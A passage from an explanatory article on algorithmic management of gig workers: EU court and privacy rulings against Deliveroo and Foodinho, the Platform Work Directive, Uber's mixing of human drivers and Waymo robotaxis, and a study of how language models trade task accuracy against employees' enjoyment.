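The court called this indirect discrimination. In European law, that means a rule that looks neutral but puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification, even if nobody intended the result. Deliveroo's index counted late absences regardless of the reasons for them. The court held that treating them all alike was unlawful because some riders had missed work for reasons that the law protects. The company had in effect traded riders' health and their right to strike for fewer empty sessions,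 whether or not anyone there saw it that way.

The riders themselves uncovered the problem, according to *L'algoritmo Franck, cieco ma non troppo* by Fassina, head of the legal office at CGIL, the union confederation behind the case. By observing the app and comparing notes with union delegates, riders had noticed that it tended to penalise people who had been on strike, fallen ill or stayed at home to look after a child. They could spot this because the rule was simple and its effects were large. A small change in the weights of a more complicated score would be much harder to detect from outside.

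The court ordered Deliveroo to change the algorithm, publicise the ruling and pay €50,000, according to *Italy*, a summary from the IOE, an international employers' organisation. In a statement quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Italian court rules against 'discriminatory' rider-ranking algorithm*, Deliveroo said that the case concerned an old, optional booking model that it no longer used in Italy or anywhere else. Although booking was optional, riders who didn't book in advance gave up the chance to secure the best hours.

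### The decisions against Foodinho

Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the Spanish delivery company Glovo, used two systems. One gave each rider an "excellence" score and used it to assign delivery slots, usually an hour long. The other, called Jarvis, decided which rider got which order. In 2021 the Italian data protection authority fined the company €2.6 million. Inside Privacy's *Italian Supervisory Authority Fines Foodinho Over Its Use of Performance Management Algorithms* describes this as the authority's first decision on the algorithmic management of gig workers.

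The authority relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. If a company uses software alone to make important decisions about people, the GDPR requires it to let them give their side, contest the result and have a human step in. Foodinho had failed to provide these safeguards. It had also failed to assess its algorithm's risks in advance and to explain how the algorithm was used, as the law firm Willkie (2021) reports.

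Feedback made up 20 per cent of the excellence score, according to Portolano's *Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence*. If the score was a simple weighted sum out of 100, a rider whose feedback fell from full marks to half marks would have lost ten points, even if customers were angry about a slow restaurant or disliked the rider's accent. The authority required Foodinho to prevent improper or discriminatory use of feedback, check the scoring and the allocation of orders for discriminatory effects, and protect riders' right to challenge decisions. Foodinho had 60 days to start and another 90 to finish reworking the algorithms.

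In November 2024 the authority fined Foodinho again, for €5 million, for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 couriers. Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024) reports that several problematic practices continued after the first fine. For instance, the company sent couriers a standard message when it blocked or deactivated their accounts, which gave them little to contest. Foodinho had about 19,000 riders at the time of the first investigation, so each fine came to roughly €140 per rider, which a company might accept as a cost of doing business.

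The same authority fined Deliveroo €2.5 million in 2021 for failing to explain clearly how its algorithms assigned orders and booked shifts, according to the legal news site JD Supra. Riders could therefore use discrimination law to challenge a ranking and privacy law to challenge secrecy about the algorithms, but neither was written for software that manages people.

### The Platform Work Directive

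The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, requires member states to pass national laws that meet its standards. One part concerns employment status. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls its workers, the law presumes that they are employees, and the platform has to prove otherwise. Another part regulates the software, and most of its protections also cover self-employed riders.

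Platforms must tell riders which kinds of decision their software makes or supports. They must also disclose the main parameters it uses, the "relative importance" of each, and how a rider's data and behaviour affect the outcome. Riders get a short version of this information by their first working day, before any change that affects their working conditions, and whenever they ask. Their representatives get a detailed version, which riders can also request.

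Some uses of data are banned altogether. A platform's software may not process data on riders' emotional state or private conversations, collect data on them while they are off duty, or try to predict whether they will strike. It may not use their data to infer their health or trade union membership either.

The directive grades human involvement by how serious the decision is.

| Decision | What the rider is entitled to |
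|---|---|
| Anything the software decides or helps to decide | An explanation, and a contact person to discuss it with |
| Refusing to pay for work, or changing the rider's contractual status | Written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and a reply within two weeks to a request for review |
| Restricting, suspending or closing the rider's account | The same, and a human being has to make the decision |

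If a decision infringes a rider's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks or pay compensation. Staff who oversee the software must have the training and authority to overrule it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. Self-employed riders who count as "business users" under a separate EU law must rely on that law for explanations and reviews.

Platforms have to evaluate whether their software raises the risk of accidents, psychological strain or physical strain. They then have to judge whether their safeguards are adequate and take preventive measures, in consultation with workers or their representatives. They may not use the software in a way that puts undue pressure on workers. The preamble to the European Union text gives reasons that include a faster pace, fewer gaps between tasks and the stress of working under unexplained rules. These duties cover only employees,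 although self-employed riders face the same traffic. A rider's protection therefore depends heavily on how courts apply the presumption of employment.

### Factors, weights and omissions

A rider can learn little about a ranking from a list of factors without their weights, because the choice of weights alone can decide who gets a task, as in the example of Ana and Ben. The directive also requires platforms to disclose the factors' relative importance, but it doesn't specify whether they have to give figures.

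Suppose a platform tells its riders that reliability counts for more than peak work. Sara scores 90 for reliability and 100 for peak work, and Luca scores 100 and 75. If the weights are 60 and 40 per cent, Sara leads 94 to 90. If they are 80 and 20 per cent, Luca leads 95 to 92. The platform's statement would stay true if it switched from one set of weights to the other. Because the switch affects working conditions, the platform would have to inform riders beforehand, but they could work out who gains from it only if they were given the new weights.

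Deliveroo's ranking ignored the reason for a rider's absence. Knowing the exact weights would not have been enough to reveal this, because a list of the factors a system uses doesn't include those it leaves out. Someone has to notice that the list makes no allowance for a rider with a fever. The directive makes this more likely by requiring platforms to consult workers' representatives before they introduce or substantially change such systems. The representatives can bring in an expert, and the platform must pay if it has more than 250 workers in the country.

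To correct the omission, a platform would have to rely on riders to report their own illnesses, because its software is not allowed to infer them from riders' data. If illness cancels the penalty, Luca has a reason to claim to have a fever on the day of the match. Asking for a doctor's note would deter him, but it would also make riders with minor illnesses see a doctor when they could have stayed in bed. A platform could avoid the problem by dropping the ranking, as Deliveroo did, though it would then need another way to discourage late cancellations.

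### Reviewing decisions one at a time

It is unclear how far the rule that a human must make the most serious decisions applies to rankings. The preamble defines restricting an account as any limit on a rider's ability to work through it, including limits on access to assignments. A court could decide that a later booking time is such a limit. If a platform with 35,000 riders demoted a tenth of them each week, and staff spent five minutes reviewing each case, the work would take about 290 hours a week, or the time of about seven full-time employees. A large company could afford that, but after checking that Sara missed two sessions, the reviewer would have little time left to find out why.

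Even a careful reviewer can miss a pattern by checking deliveries one at a time. Suppose Sara and Luca wait outside the same restaurants and are usually equally close to an order. When they are, the software tends to choose whoever has been faster on similar routes. Sara is quicker uphill, and over a month she gets 28 of their 40 deliveries to the top of the town. If she asks about any one of them, the platform can truthfully reply that she was near and likely to be quick, and a reviewer would find nothing to correct. But if each delivery had been decided by a coin toss, the chance of Sara getting at least 28 would have been below 1 per cent. Like the experienced caseworkers who kept receiving the difficult families, she keeps getting the climbs, which becomes clear only when someone counts all 40 deliveries.

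The directive does require platforms to look beyond individual decisions. At least every two years, they must work with workers' representatives to evaluate how automated decisions affect workers. The preamble also mentions a right to an explanation for "a set of decisions", although the article that creates the right refers only to "any decision". However, an evaluation obliges a platform to change its software only if it reveals a high risk of discrimination or an infringement of someone's rights, and giving the hilly deliveries to the fastest rider may involve neither. Many people also do the job for only a few months, so they may leave before an evaluation takes place. If Sara is an employee, the health rules could help, because repeated climbs are a physical strain that the platform ought to assess.

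Riders themselves may find such patterns sooner. The directive entitles them to a portable copy of the data they generate, including ratings, and requires platforms to give them a private channel for contacting one another. They could then pool their records, as British drivers did for the audit of Uber's pay, and count how often each rider is assigned hilly routes.

### The case for the law and the platforms' objections

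Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) argue in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, written for the campaign group Human Rights Watch, that without such a law workers have to uncover and challenge each system separately. In the group's survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once, and nearly half of those workers said the platform later cleared them of wrongdoing. These figures are self-reported and come from outside the EU, but if they are roughly right, automated deactivation makes many mistakes that a person might have caught. In the group's research across a dozen countries, drivers also said they accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings.

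Regulators and courts already use existing law to act against platforms. In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems. Also in 2026, judges in Milan put Glovo's and Deliveroo's Italian subsidiaries under court supervision in a labour exploitation case. Simet and Bacciarelli welcome these cases but argue that workers should not have to secure their rights one lawsuit at a time. Foodinho's record in Italy supports their argument, since the company was still breaking the law three years after its first fine.

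Platforms answer that riders value being free to choose when they work, as Deliveroo did in its response to the Bologna ruling. If courts treat more riders as employees, companies may prefer to give them fixed shifts. Employers also complain of uncertainty. Parekh and Bell point out in *EU Platform Work Directive*, a briefing from the employment law firm Littler, that each member state decides how to implement the rules. A platform in several countries could therefore face different tests of who is an employee.

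Another possible objection to disclosing the formula is that riders will game it. This does harm where the score is a poor measure of what the platform wants, which gives the platform a reason to improve the score. For example, if only weekend evenings count as peak work, a rider could work those and neglect busy weekday lunches. But Deliveroo wanted riders to give 24 hours' notice, so a rider who did so to protect her score was doing what the company hoped. A more serious worry is that a detailed account of how a company assigns orders could help competitors copy its method.

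### Which countries have acted

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to a survey by the news site EUobserver cited in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the rules, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers.

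Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) reports that Germany had not published a draft by late September, when its upper house asked the government for a bill. The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries that are late, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million over a directive on whistle-blowers. About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms, and most of them cannot yet rely on national laws that fully carry out the Platform Work Directive.

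A global treaty is at an earlier stage. On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, adopted Convention No. 193, on decent work in the platform economy. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) calls it the first global treaty to set binding labour standards for gig work.

The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) requires less of platforms than the directive. Platforms must tell workers that they use automated systems and how far these affect working conditions and access to work. Workers can ask for a written explanation of significant decisions that harm them, and for a review if the platform withholds pay or closes their account. The convention requires "appropriate human involvement" in both, but it doesn't require a human to make any decision. According to a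 critique published by Bot Populi, platforms need not reveal the objectives built into their software or the kinds of data it uses, and negotiators dropped several stronger provisions on transparency. Governments must also protect platforms' commercially sensitive information, which could give companies grounds to keep their weights secret.

The convention gives workers, whatever their employment status, the right to leave a situation that they reasonably believe puts their life or health in imminent and serious danger, "without suffering undue consequences". This provision suits delivery work well. A rider who stopped work in a thunderstorm could argue that a lower reliability score was an undue consequence. The convention binds only countries that ratify it and comes into force a year after the second ratification.

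## Robotaxis and human drivers on the same app

In Austin and Atlanta, a passenger who orders an Uber may get a human driver or a robotaxi, a taxi that drives itself. The robotaxis belong to Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and for now passengers in these cities can book them only through Uber. Uber's software therefore divides trips between people and machines that can do the same job. Waymo plans to launch its own app in both cities in January 2028, which could break up the current coalition of Uber, Waymo and the drivers.

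### Who gets the trip

When a passenger orders one of four standard ride types, such as UberX or Uber Comfort, Uber may offer a Waymo at the same price as a ride with a driver, according to its *Riders in Austin and Atlanta can now access Waymo autonomous rides* (2026). If the passenger declines or doesn't respond, the app sends a driver. Passengers who prefer a Waymo can turn on a setting that improves their chances of getting one, but Uber doesn't promise them one (*Your autonomous ride is arriving now*).

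Human drivers still get all requests for large, premium or shared rides, all bookings from teenagers' accounts, all airport trips and all trips outside Waymo's service area. That area is growing. In Austin, it went from 40 to 130 square miles in a year, and Waymo had 300 cars there by April 2026 (Axios, *What Waymo's future in Austin may look like*, 2026).

The companies' public explanations don't cover the most important case, in which a driver and a Waymo are both close to the passenger. Waymo says only that passengers can get a match if they are in the service area and a vehicle is nearby. Which one Uber sends may depend on how it pays Waymo. Suppose a passenger pays $20. If Uber would pay a driver $12 for the trip or Waymo $15, it makes $3 more by sending the driver. But if Uber pays a fixed daily sum for each Waymo, using an idle one costs it nothing extra, while a driver still costs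 $12. An allocator that maximised profit would favour drivers if Uber paid by the trip at these rates, and robotaxis if it paid by the day. The contract is private, and its terms can't be inferred from the fare, which is the same either way.

It can also be hard to tell which company controls a car between trips. In May 2026, dozens of empty Waymos circled a cul-de-sac in Atlanta, and Waymo blamed Uber's routing, according to The Next Web's *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta* (2026).

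### Priority rules and profit

When robotaxis and human drivers are both available, a company can send robotaxis first, send drivers first, or divide trips in proportion to the number of each. *Ride-Sharing Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (Wei, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) assumes that drivers come first, because the company would want to keep them on the platform. *Mixed Autonomy in Ride-Sharing Networks* (Wei, Pedarsani and Coogan, 2019) compares all three rules and proves that the company's maximum profit is the same under each.

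In their model, passengers appear at a steady rate in several places, and the company sets fares and drivers' pay in each. Drivers take part only if they expect to earn at least as much as they could elsewhere. Every robotaxi costs the company a fixed sum per period, whether or not it carries anyone.

Suppose an area has 60 drivers and 40 robotaxis, every trip takes an hour, and drivers could earn $20 an hour in other jobs. With 100 requests an hour, every vehicle has a passenger and the priority rule makes no difference. If requests fall to 80, the rule determines which 20 vehicles have no passenger.

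| Priority | Trips for drivers | Pay per trip needed to keep all 60 drivers | Average hourly pay if a trip still pays $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers first | 60 | $20 | $20.00 |
| In proportion | 48 | $25 | $16.00 |
| Robotaxis first | 40 | $30 | $13.33 |

The third column follows from the model's formula for pay. If $x_i$ drivers at place $i$ share $m_i$ trips, each trip has to pay

$$c_i=\frac{x_i}{m_i}\,(1-\beta)\,\omega,$$

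where $\omega$ is what a driver could earn elsewhere over a typical stay on the platform and $1-\beta$ is the chance that a driver leaves after each period. The product $(1-\beta)\omega$ is the driver's outside earnings per period, here $20.

The company spends $1,200 an hour on drivers whichever rule it uses, because 60 trips at $20, 48 at $25 and 40 at $30 all come to the same total. Its spending on robotaxis doesn't change either. But it is paying for 20 vehicles it doesn't need, and it could save $400 an hour by having 20 fewer drivers. Every vehicle would then have a passenger. Wei and colleagues proved that whenever the most profitable plan uses both drivers and robotaxis in the same place, no vehicle goes without a passenger, so the priority rule makes no difference.

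The company's most profitable plan is to use only human drivers if robotaxis are expensive enough, and only robotaxis if they are cheap enough. At costs in between, using both is sometimes most profitable. In that case, the robotaxis go from one passenger to the next without ever driving empty, and new drivers join wherever passengers would otherwise have no ride.

The result depends on steady demand and on the company being free to choose the size of its fleet. Neither condition holds in Austin or Atlanta. Uber doesn't own the Waymos, and a fleet large enough for Friday evening will be partly idle on Tuesday morning. At such times the priority rule does decide who waits. Pay per trip won't necessarily rise to make up for the wait, so drivers' outcomes may be closer to those in the last column of the table.

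The model is also of little use for judging how robotaxis affect drivers, because it assumes that the company always pays drivers exactly enough to keep them from leaving. Under that assumption, no priority rule could make drivers better or worse off.

### Drivers who choose where to wait

A company can send a robotaxi anywhere, but drivers go where they expect to earn most. Many drivers may queue in a busy district while passengers elsewhere can't get a ride. *The Impact of Autonomous Vehicles on Ride-Hailing Platforms with Strategic Human Drivers* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies a company with a fixed number of robotaxis and human drivers. Sending the robotaxis wherever they earn most and leaving the rest to the drivers can reduce the company's total profit, even though it keeps the whole fare from a robotaxi trip and only a commission from a driver's trip.

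Suppose ten robotaxis and ten drivers are waiting in a city centre. Ten passengers want rides in the centre and ten in a suburb, but the drivers won't travel to the suburb without a passenger. After costs, the company makes $20 from a robotaxi trip in the centre, $16 from one in the suburb and $5 from a driver's trip.

| | Robotaxi trips | Drivers' trips | Company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis take the centre | 10 | 0 | $200 |
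| Robotaxis take the suburb | 10 | 10 | $210 |

Here the company earns more by giving the convenient trips to the drivers, and twice as many passengers get a ride. Gao and colleagues proved that in a network of two regions, the robotaxis-first rule never loses more than 20 per cent of the best possible profit. Their simulations suggest that the same limit applies to larger networks, though they haven't proved it. The rule loses nothing if the robotaxis can serve everyone, or if the drivers serve all the passengers the robotaxis don't.

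They also found that the company may profit from hiding some requests from drivers, even if no robotaxi takes them. With fewer trips offered in the centre, drivers there wait in a longer queue, and some leave for places where drivers are scarcer. The company gains from the extra trips in those places, but some passengers in the centre miss rides that waiting drivers would have given them. If a company told its software only to maximise profit, the software could arrive at this policy without anyone having decided how many stranded passengers a given profit was worth.

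Real robotaxis tend to do the opposite of what is best in the example. Uber says in a policy paper that robotaxis typically stay in dense urban areas, where profits are highest, and that human drivers make it possible to serve everywhere else (described in Axios' *Uber tries a different playbook with robotaxi policy push*, 2026). This may leave drivers with more of the trips that end far from the next passenger.

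### What has happened to drivers' pay

Drivers in Atlanta have reported lower pay, longer waits and fewer trips since Waymo arrived in June 2025, according to Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026). In August 2026, Liza Ramsey of the Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union asked the city council to act. The union has no combined figures, only anecdotes and screenshots of earnings that members share in a WhatsApp group. Ramsey acknowledged that higher costs for petrol, insurance and maintenance could be part of the problem.

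Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, has said that drivers in Austin and Atlanta are "making more money", and also that Uber is recruiting fewer drivers there, partly to protect their earnings. Having fewer drivers can raise average earnings even when robotaxis take some of the trips. Suppose 100 drivers make 1,000 trips a day, then robotaxis take over 200 of those trips and the number of drivers falls to 75. Each driver now makes 10.7 trips instead of 10. At the same pay per trip, the average driver earns 7 per cent more, although drivers as a group earn 20 per cent less. Khosrowshahi could therefore be right about average earnings even if people who would have driven for Uber lose the chance to do so.

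The most detailed public figures come from Gridwise, a company that tracks drivers' earnings. Gridwise (2026) compared five cities with robotaxis (Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco) with the country as a whole. Trips per hour fell by 5.32 per cent in the five cities and by 2.56 per cent nationwide. Quartz reports that these figures compare the last quarter of 2025 with the same quarter a year earlier. At these rates, a driver who used to make 80 trips in a 40-hour week would make about four fewer in the five cities, compared with two fewer nationwide.

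Total pay varies much more between cities. Gridwise's earlier analysis, *How Are Robotaxis Affecting Driver Pay in AV Cities?*, gives the changes below. Incentive pay covers extras such as a bonus for a streak of trips.

| | Monthly pay | Incentive pay per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | −18.4% | −65.3% |
| Phoenix | −9.0% | −64.0% |
| Austin | −7.0% | −33.0% |
| San Francisco | +7.8% | about the same as nationwide |
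| Nationwide | +8.0% | −47.1% |

In October 2026, *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reported further Gridwise data showing that drivers in Los Angeles had worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. But robotaxis can't be the whole explanation for the drop in pay there, because Waymo also has its own app in San Francisco, where pay rose. Uber and Lyft cut incentives especially sharply in Los Angeles, and monthly pay also depends on how many hours people drive. Drivers in Los Angeles may have driven less because there were fewer passengers, because they had found other work, or because the pay no longer seemed worth it. Hours also make the rise in San Francisco hard to interpret. Gridwise notes that hourly pay fell there, so drivers may have earned more only by working longer.

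Averages can also hide large losses for individual drivers. Some experienced drivers in Austin reported earning 30 to 40 per cent less than a year before, according to The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay*. Gridwise's data showed only a small decline. People who have lost a lot are more likely to talk to a journalist, but a driver who relied on short trips in the city centre could well have lost far more than the average.

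More recent figures, to mid-2026, look better for those who still drive. Gridwise found that in San Francisco the platforms' typical fee per trip fell from $3.10 to $1.64 while the typical fare stayed at $16.95, and drivers earned 16 per cent more per quarter. In Atlanta the fee fell from 18.4 to 13.1 per cent of the fare. Across the five cities, incentives fell by 23 cents a trip but bonuses rose by 93 cents. Competition from Waymo may have led the platforms to cut their fees. But these fees are far below the half of the fare that Len Sherman calculated for Uber, so the two sets of figures probably measure different things.

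Gridwise relies on its own private data, which lose drivers once they quit. Its five cities may also differ from the rest of the country in ways unrelated to robotaxis. Uber could run a better test. Uber says drivers outside Waymo's service area shouldn't see any effect on trip requests, and each time that area grew in Austin, some neighbourhoods gained robotaxis while others nearby did not. Uber could compare drivers' trips and waiting times in both groups of neighbourhoods, before and after each expansion, and publish the results. The Atlanta union's demands include more data reporting.

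### Why Waymo might leave

Waymo has told Uber that it will launch its own app in Austin and Atlanta in January 2028. According to Transport Topics' *Waymo explores options to leave Uber robotaxi deal*, Waymo's current cars will stay on Uber until at least May of that year, when the contract ends. The launch will also end Waymo's exclusivity on Uber in the two cities, so Uber can then add robotaxis from other companies.

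In the theory of the core, a group refuses any deal that gives it less than it could earn on its own. Suppose Uber, its drivers and Waymo together earn 100 a day in one city after costs, and Uber and its drivers would earn 60 if they had to compete with a separate Waymo app. Uber and its drivers would then refuse any deal that left them with less than 60, so Waymo could get at most 40. It would accept no less than it could earn alone.

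| | Waymo alone | Uber and drivers without Waymo | All together | Waymo's share if nobody gains by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo has few cars and no local customers | 10 | 60 | 100 | 10 to 40 |
| Waymo has a successful app elsewhere | 35 | 60 | 100 | 35 to 40 |
| Passengers prefer Waymo's own app | 45 | 60 | 100 | None, so Waymo leaves |
| The law requires drivers for most rides | 0 | 60 | 80 | 0 to 20 |

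In the third row, separate services earn a total of 105, more than they earn when combined. This could happen if some passengers value being sure of a robotaxi. In a Bloomberg interview quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026), Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called booking through a partner "a little bit of a crapshoot", because passengers didn't know whether they would get a Waymo. Mixing the two kinds of vehicle keeps waits short for passengers who don't mind which they get, but makes the service worse for those with a preference.

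The figures in the table are invented, because outsiders don't know how Uber and Waymo split a fare, what a Waymo costs to run, or how many passengers would switch apps. There are only rough clues. Waymo provides more than 500,000 trips a week with about 4,000 cars, mostly without Uber's help, so it can clearly earn a lot on its own. Uber complained privately that the economics of the partnership were unsustainable, which suggests it thought Waymo's share was too high. When news of Waymo's plans broke, Uber's share price fell more than 4 per cent, so investors evidently thought Uber had more to gain from keeping the arrangement.

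Uber is also improving its alternatives to Waymo. Smart Cities Dive reports that Uber plans to obtain up to 20,000 self-driving cars from Lucid and has ordered 10,000 from Rivian, with an option on 40,000 more. If these cars let Uber and its drivers earn 75 without Waymo instead of 60, the most Waymo could demand would fall from 40 to 25.

### Laws that would keep them together

Uber is asking lawmakers to require what it calls hybrid networks, in which robotaxis and human drivers share a platform. eWeek's *Uber and Waymo Push Competing Visions for Federal Robotaxi Rules* (2026) describes wording that an Uber lobbyist circulated in New Jersey. The wording would require human drivers to complete 85 per cent of rides for three years on any platform that offered driverless ones. It is not in the state's pending bill, and no legislature has passed it.

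Such a law would make it much harder for Waymo to leave Uber, though it wouldn't forbid it. For every 15 driverless rides, Waymo would need 85 with human drivers, so it would have to recruit a large workforce or join a company that already had one. The last row of the table shows the result if Waymo could earn nothing alone and the limit on robotaxi rides cut the total from 100 to 80. Total earnings would be 25 lower than with separate services, but Uber and its drivers could still gain up to 20, because Waymo could no longer earn 45 alone. Waymo might also choose not to operate in the state, which would leave Uber with one less competitor.

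Uber argues that a market with only robotaxis would give Waymo a monopoly and put drivers out of work. Its policy chief, Javi Correoso, told officials in Washington DC that one driverless car displaces about four drivers, according to The Next Web's *Uber lost the self-driving race. Now it wants to write the rules*. In the same article, Greg Rogers of the think tank The Innovation Majority calls Uber's plan an attempt at "regulatory capture", in which a company shapes the rules to suit itself. Waymo considers hybrid rules unnecessary because it already operates alongside human-driven services, according to HRD's *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union*.

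The fear of a monopoly is reasonable, since a company with no competitors could raise fares, and the table leaves out passengers. But the New Jersey wording would make every robotaxi company depend on a business with many human drivers, and Uber has the most. The law could therefore strengthen Uber, which is already dominant, in order to protect passengers from another dominant company.

Drivers might gain less than the 85 per cent figure suggests. In the worked example, Ana lost her share of the earnings when the firm could replace her with a machine. The law would stop a platform from replacing most of its drivers with machines, but the platform could still replace one driver with another. If the reserved rides attracted more people to the job, drivers would spend longer waiting, and the platform could hold pay at roughly what they could earn elsewhere. To keep more of the gain, drivers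 would need a limit on their numbers, a minimum rate of pay or the power to bargain together.

A charge on robotaxi rides would compensate drivers without forcing the companies to work together. The Atlanta union wants 50 cents to a dollar per ride for training and grants. Axios' *Waymo expects D.C. robotaxi talks to continue this summer* (2026) describes a proposal in Washington DC to charge 15 cents a mile and split the revenue between public transport and drivers who lose work. The charge for a five-mile trip would be 75 cents, plus the charge for any empty miles. Waymo supports helping drivers find other work and has offered a $20 million fund for those it displaces. If Correoso's estimate is right, Waymo's 4,000 cars have displaced about 16,000 drivers, and the fund would give each of them $1,250. The Atlanta union's charge, applied to every Waymo ride in the country, would raise between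 $13 million and $26 million a year.

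## Language models as managers: what they trade off

Uber's dispatch software follows rules that the company wrote and could in principle publish. A language model can assign work from a plain description of the tasks and the people. Its decisions favour some goals over others even if nobody has chosen a weight for speed, quality or job satisfaction. Researchers can estimate the implied weights by giving the model many similar choices and recording where its answers change.

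### Accuracy against enjoyment

In 1973 the economist Herbert Simon asked whether organisations should give up some efficiency to make work rewarding. Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues put a version of that question to 800 people and 21 language models in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026). Each played a manager who chose whether to give a special project to an AI system or to a human employee, who would do it instead of their usual task.

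The manager saw two figures. One was the employee's expected accuracy minus the AI's, which ranged from −35 to 35 points. The other was how much the employee would enjoy the project compared with their usual task, from −100 (much less) to 100 (much more). The researchers asked managers to assume that the AI and the employee would take equally long, that the accuracy figure already included any effect of enjoyment on effort, and that each project involved a randomly chosen employee. These assumptions removed most of the business reasons for giving people work they like, so a manager who gave up accuracy for enjoyment was doing it mainly for the employee's sake.

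There were 315 combinations of the two figures. In the first experiment, 200 people each decided 63 cases, so every combination received 40 answers. Each model also answered every combination 40 times. Collins and colleagues then fitted a logistic model, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

$$\Pr(\text{employee gets the project})=\sigma(\beta_0+\beta_a\Delta+\beta_e\rho),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

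Here $\Delta$ is the difference in accuracy, $\rho$ is the enjoyment figure, and the coefficients $\beta_a$ and $\beta_e$ measure how strongly each affects the choice. The constant $\beta_0$ measures any general preference for the employee or the AI. The exchange rate is $\beta_a/\beta_e$, the number of points of enjoyment that offset one point of accuracy.

For people, the rate was 3.46 (95 per cent confidence interval 3.11 to 3.87). If the AI is 10 points more accurate than the employee, and we leave $\beta_0$ aside, the employee has a 29 per cent chance of getting the project when they would enjoy it no more than their usual work. The chance rises to 50 per cent when they would enjoy it about 35 points more.

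The exchange rate shows the point of balance but not how consistently a manager follows it. If both coefficients were ten times as large, the rate would stay the same, but the employee's chance at 25 points of enjoyment would be 8 per cent instead of 44.

People also cared more about sparing an employee an unpleasant project than about offering a pleasant one. When the researchers estimated the two effects separately, 3.01 points of lost enjoyment offset one point of accuracy, compared with 4.05 points of added enjoyment. So if the employee was 10 points more accurate, about 30 points of dislike were enough for people to give the project to the AI, but if the AI was 10 points more accurate, it took about 40 points of enjoyment for them to give it to the employee.

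The participants were Americans recruited online, not necessarily managers, and their choices affected no real employees. A manager with a deadline might give up less accuracy. The result doesn't seem to depend on seeing exact numbers. In a smaller follow-up, 39 people saw only positions on a scale, and their rate was 2.85, compared with 3.23 for people who saw the same cases with numbers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

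### The exchange rates of 21 models

Most of the language models also gave up some accuracy for enjoyment, but how much varied widely, even within a model family. Thirteen of the 21 had exchange rates significantly different from people's. Eight of those required more enjoyment for each point of accuracy given up, with rates from about 4 to 25. GPT-5 usually chose the more accurate worker. Grok 4.20 gave projects to employees mainly when they were both more accurate and would enjoy the work. Six models gave more weight to offering pleasant work than to sparing someone unpleasant work, the opposite of what people did.

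At a rate above 20, enjoyment in practice never outweighs accuracy. The smallest difference in accuracy in the experiment was 5 points, so making up for it would take more than 100 points of enjoyment, and the scale stopped at 100.

In the second experiment, 600 other people and the same models saw each project labelled as low, medium or high stakes for the organisation. People's exchange rate rose from 2.96 at low stakes to 4.03 at medium and 6.11 at high. The models' rates also rose, but usually by much more.

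| | People | The 21 models |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange rate at low stakes | 2.96 | Lower than people's in 17 models |
| Exchange rate at high stakes | 6.11 | Higher than people's in 19 models, and above 20 in 11 |
| Rise from low to high stakes | 3.2 | Median of 18.1 |

At high stakes, people would still tend to choose an employee who was 5 points less accurate than the AI if the project added more than about 31 points of enjoyment. Five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, never did.

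Collins and colleagues could measure how much reasoning ten of the models produced before answering. All ten produced more when accuracy and enjoyment favored different workers. But nine of them produced less when the stakes were high than when they were low, perhaps because they simply picked the more accurate worker.

Collins and colleagues do not argue that the human rates are the right ones. A hospital may well want to ignore enjoyment when an error could kill a patient. But an organisation that wants this should choose it, and know how much the label "high stakes" will change the assignments.

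### How a new model changes labour policy

Suppose a company uses a language model to decide who writes its market reports. The AI writer is 5 points more accurate than Maya, an analyst, but she would enjoy the work 50 points more than her usual task. Whether the model assigns her the reports depends on how much accuracy it will trade for her enjoyment.

| Exchange rate | Enjoyment needed to offset 5 points of accuracy | Who writes the reports |
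|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 17.5 | Maya |
| 8 | 40 | Maya |
| 15 | 75 | The AI |
| 25 | 125, which is off the scale | The AI |

If the company replaces a model whose rate is 8 with one whose rate is 15, Maya loses the reports. The company may have switched because the new model was cheaper or better at programming, and it may not have changed its instructions to the model. Accuracy rises by 5 points, so a manager who looked only at report quality would think the upgrade had gone well. But Maya may now spend her days checking the AI's work, the kind of task that Collins and colleagues warn people may find more unpleasant.

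A change of label can have the same effect. A model might have a rate of 2 at low stakes and 20 at high stakes, which is close to the median swing. Maya would then get the reports if her department labels them low-stakes and lose them if it labels them high-stakes. A department head who labels everything "high stakes" to attract attention would unintentionally take the enjoyable work away from the staff. With a typical human manager, Maya would keep the reports under either label.

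This creates a problem for disclosure rules like those in the EU's Platform Work Directive. A company that leaves its assignments to an off-the-shelf language model has no list of weights to disclose. It would have to measure them first, and again whenever its supplier updated the model.

### Dividing tasks among unequal workers

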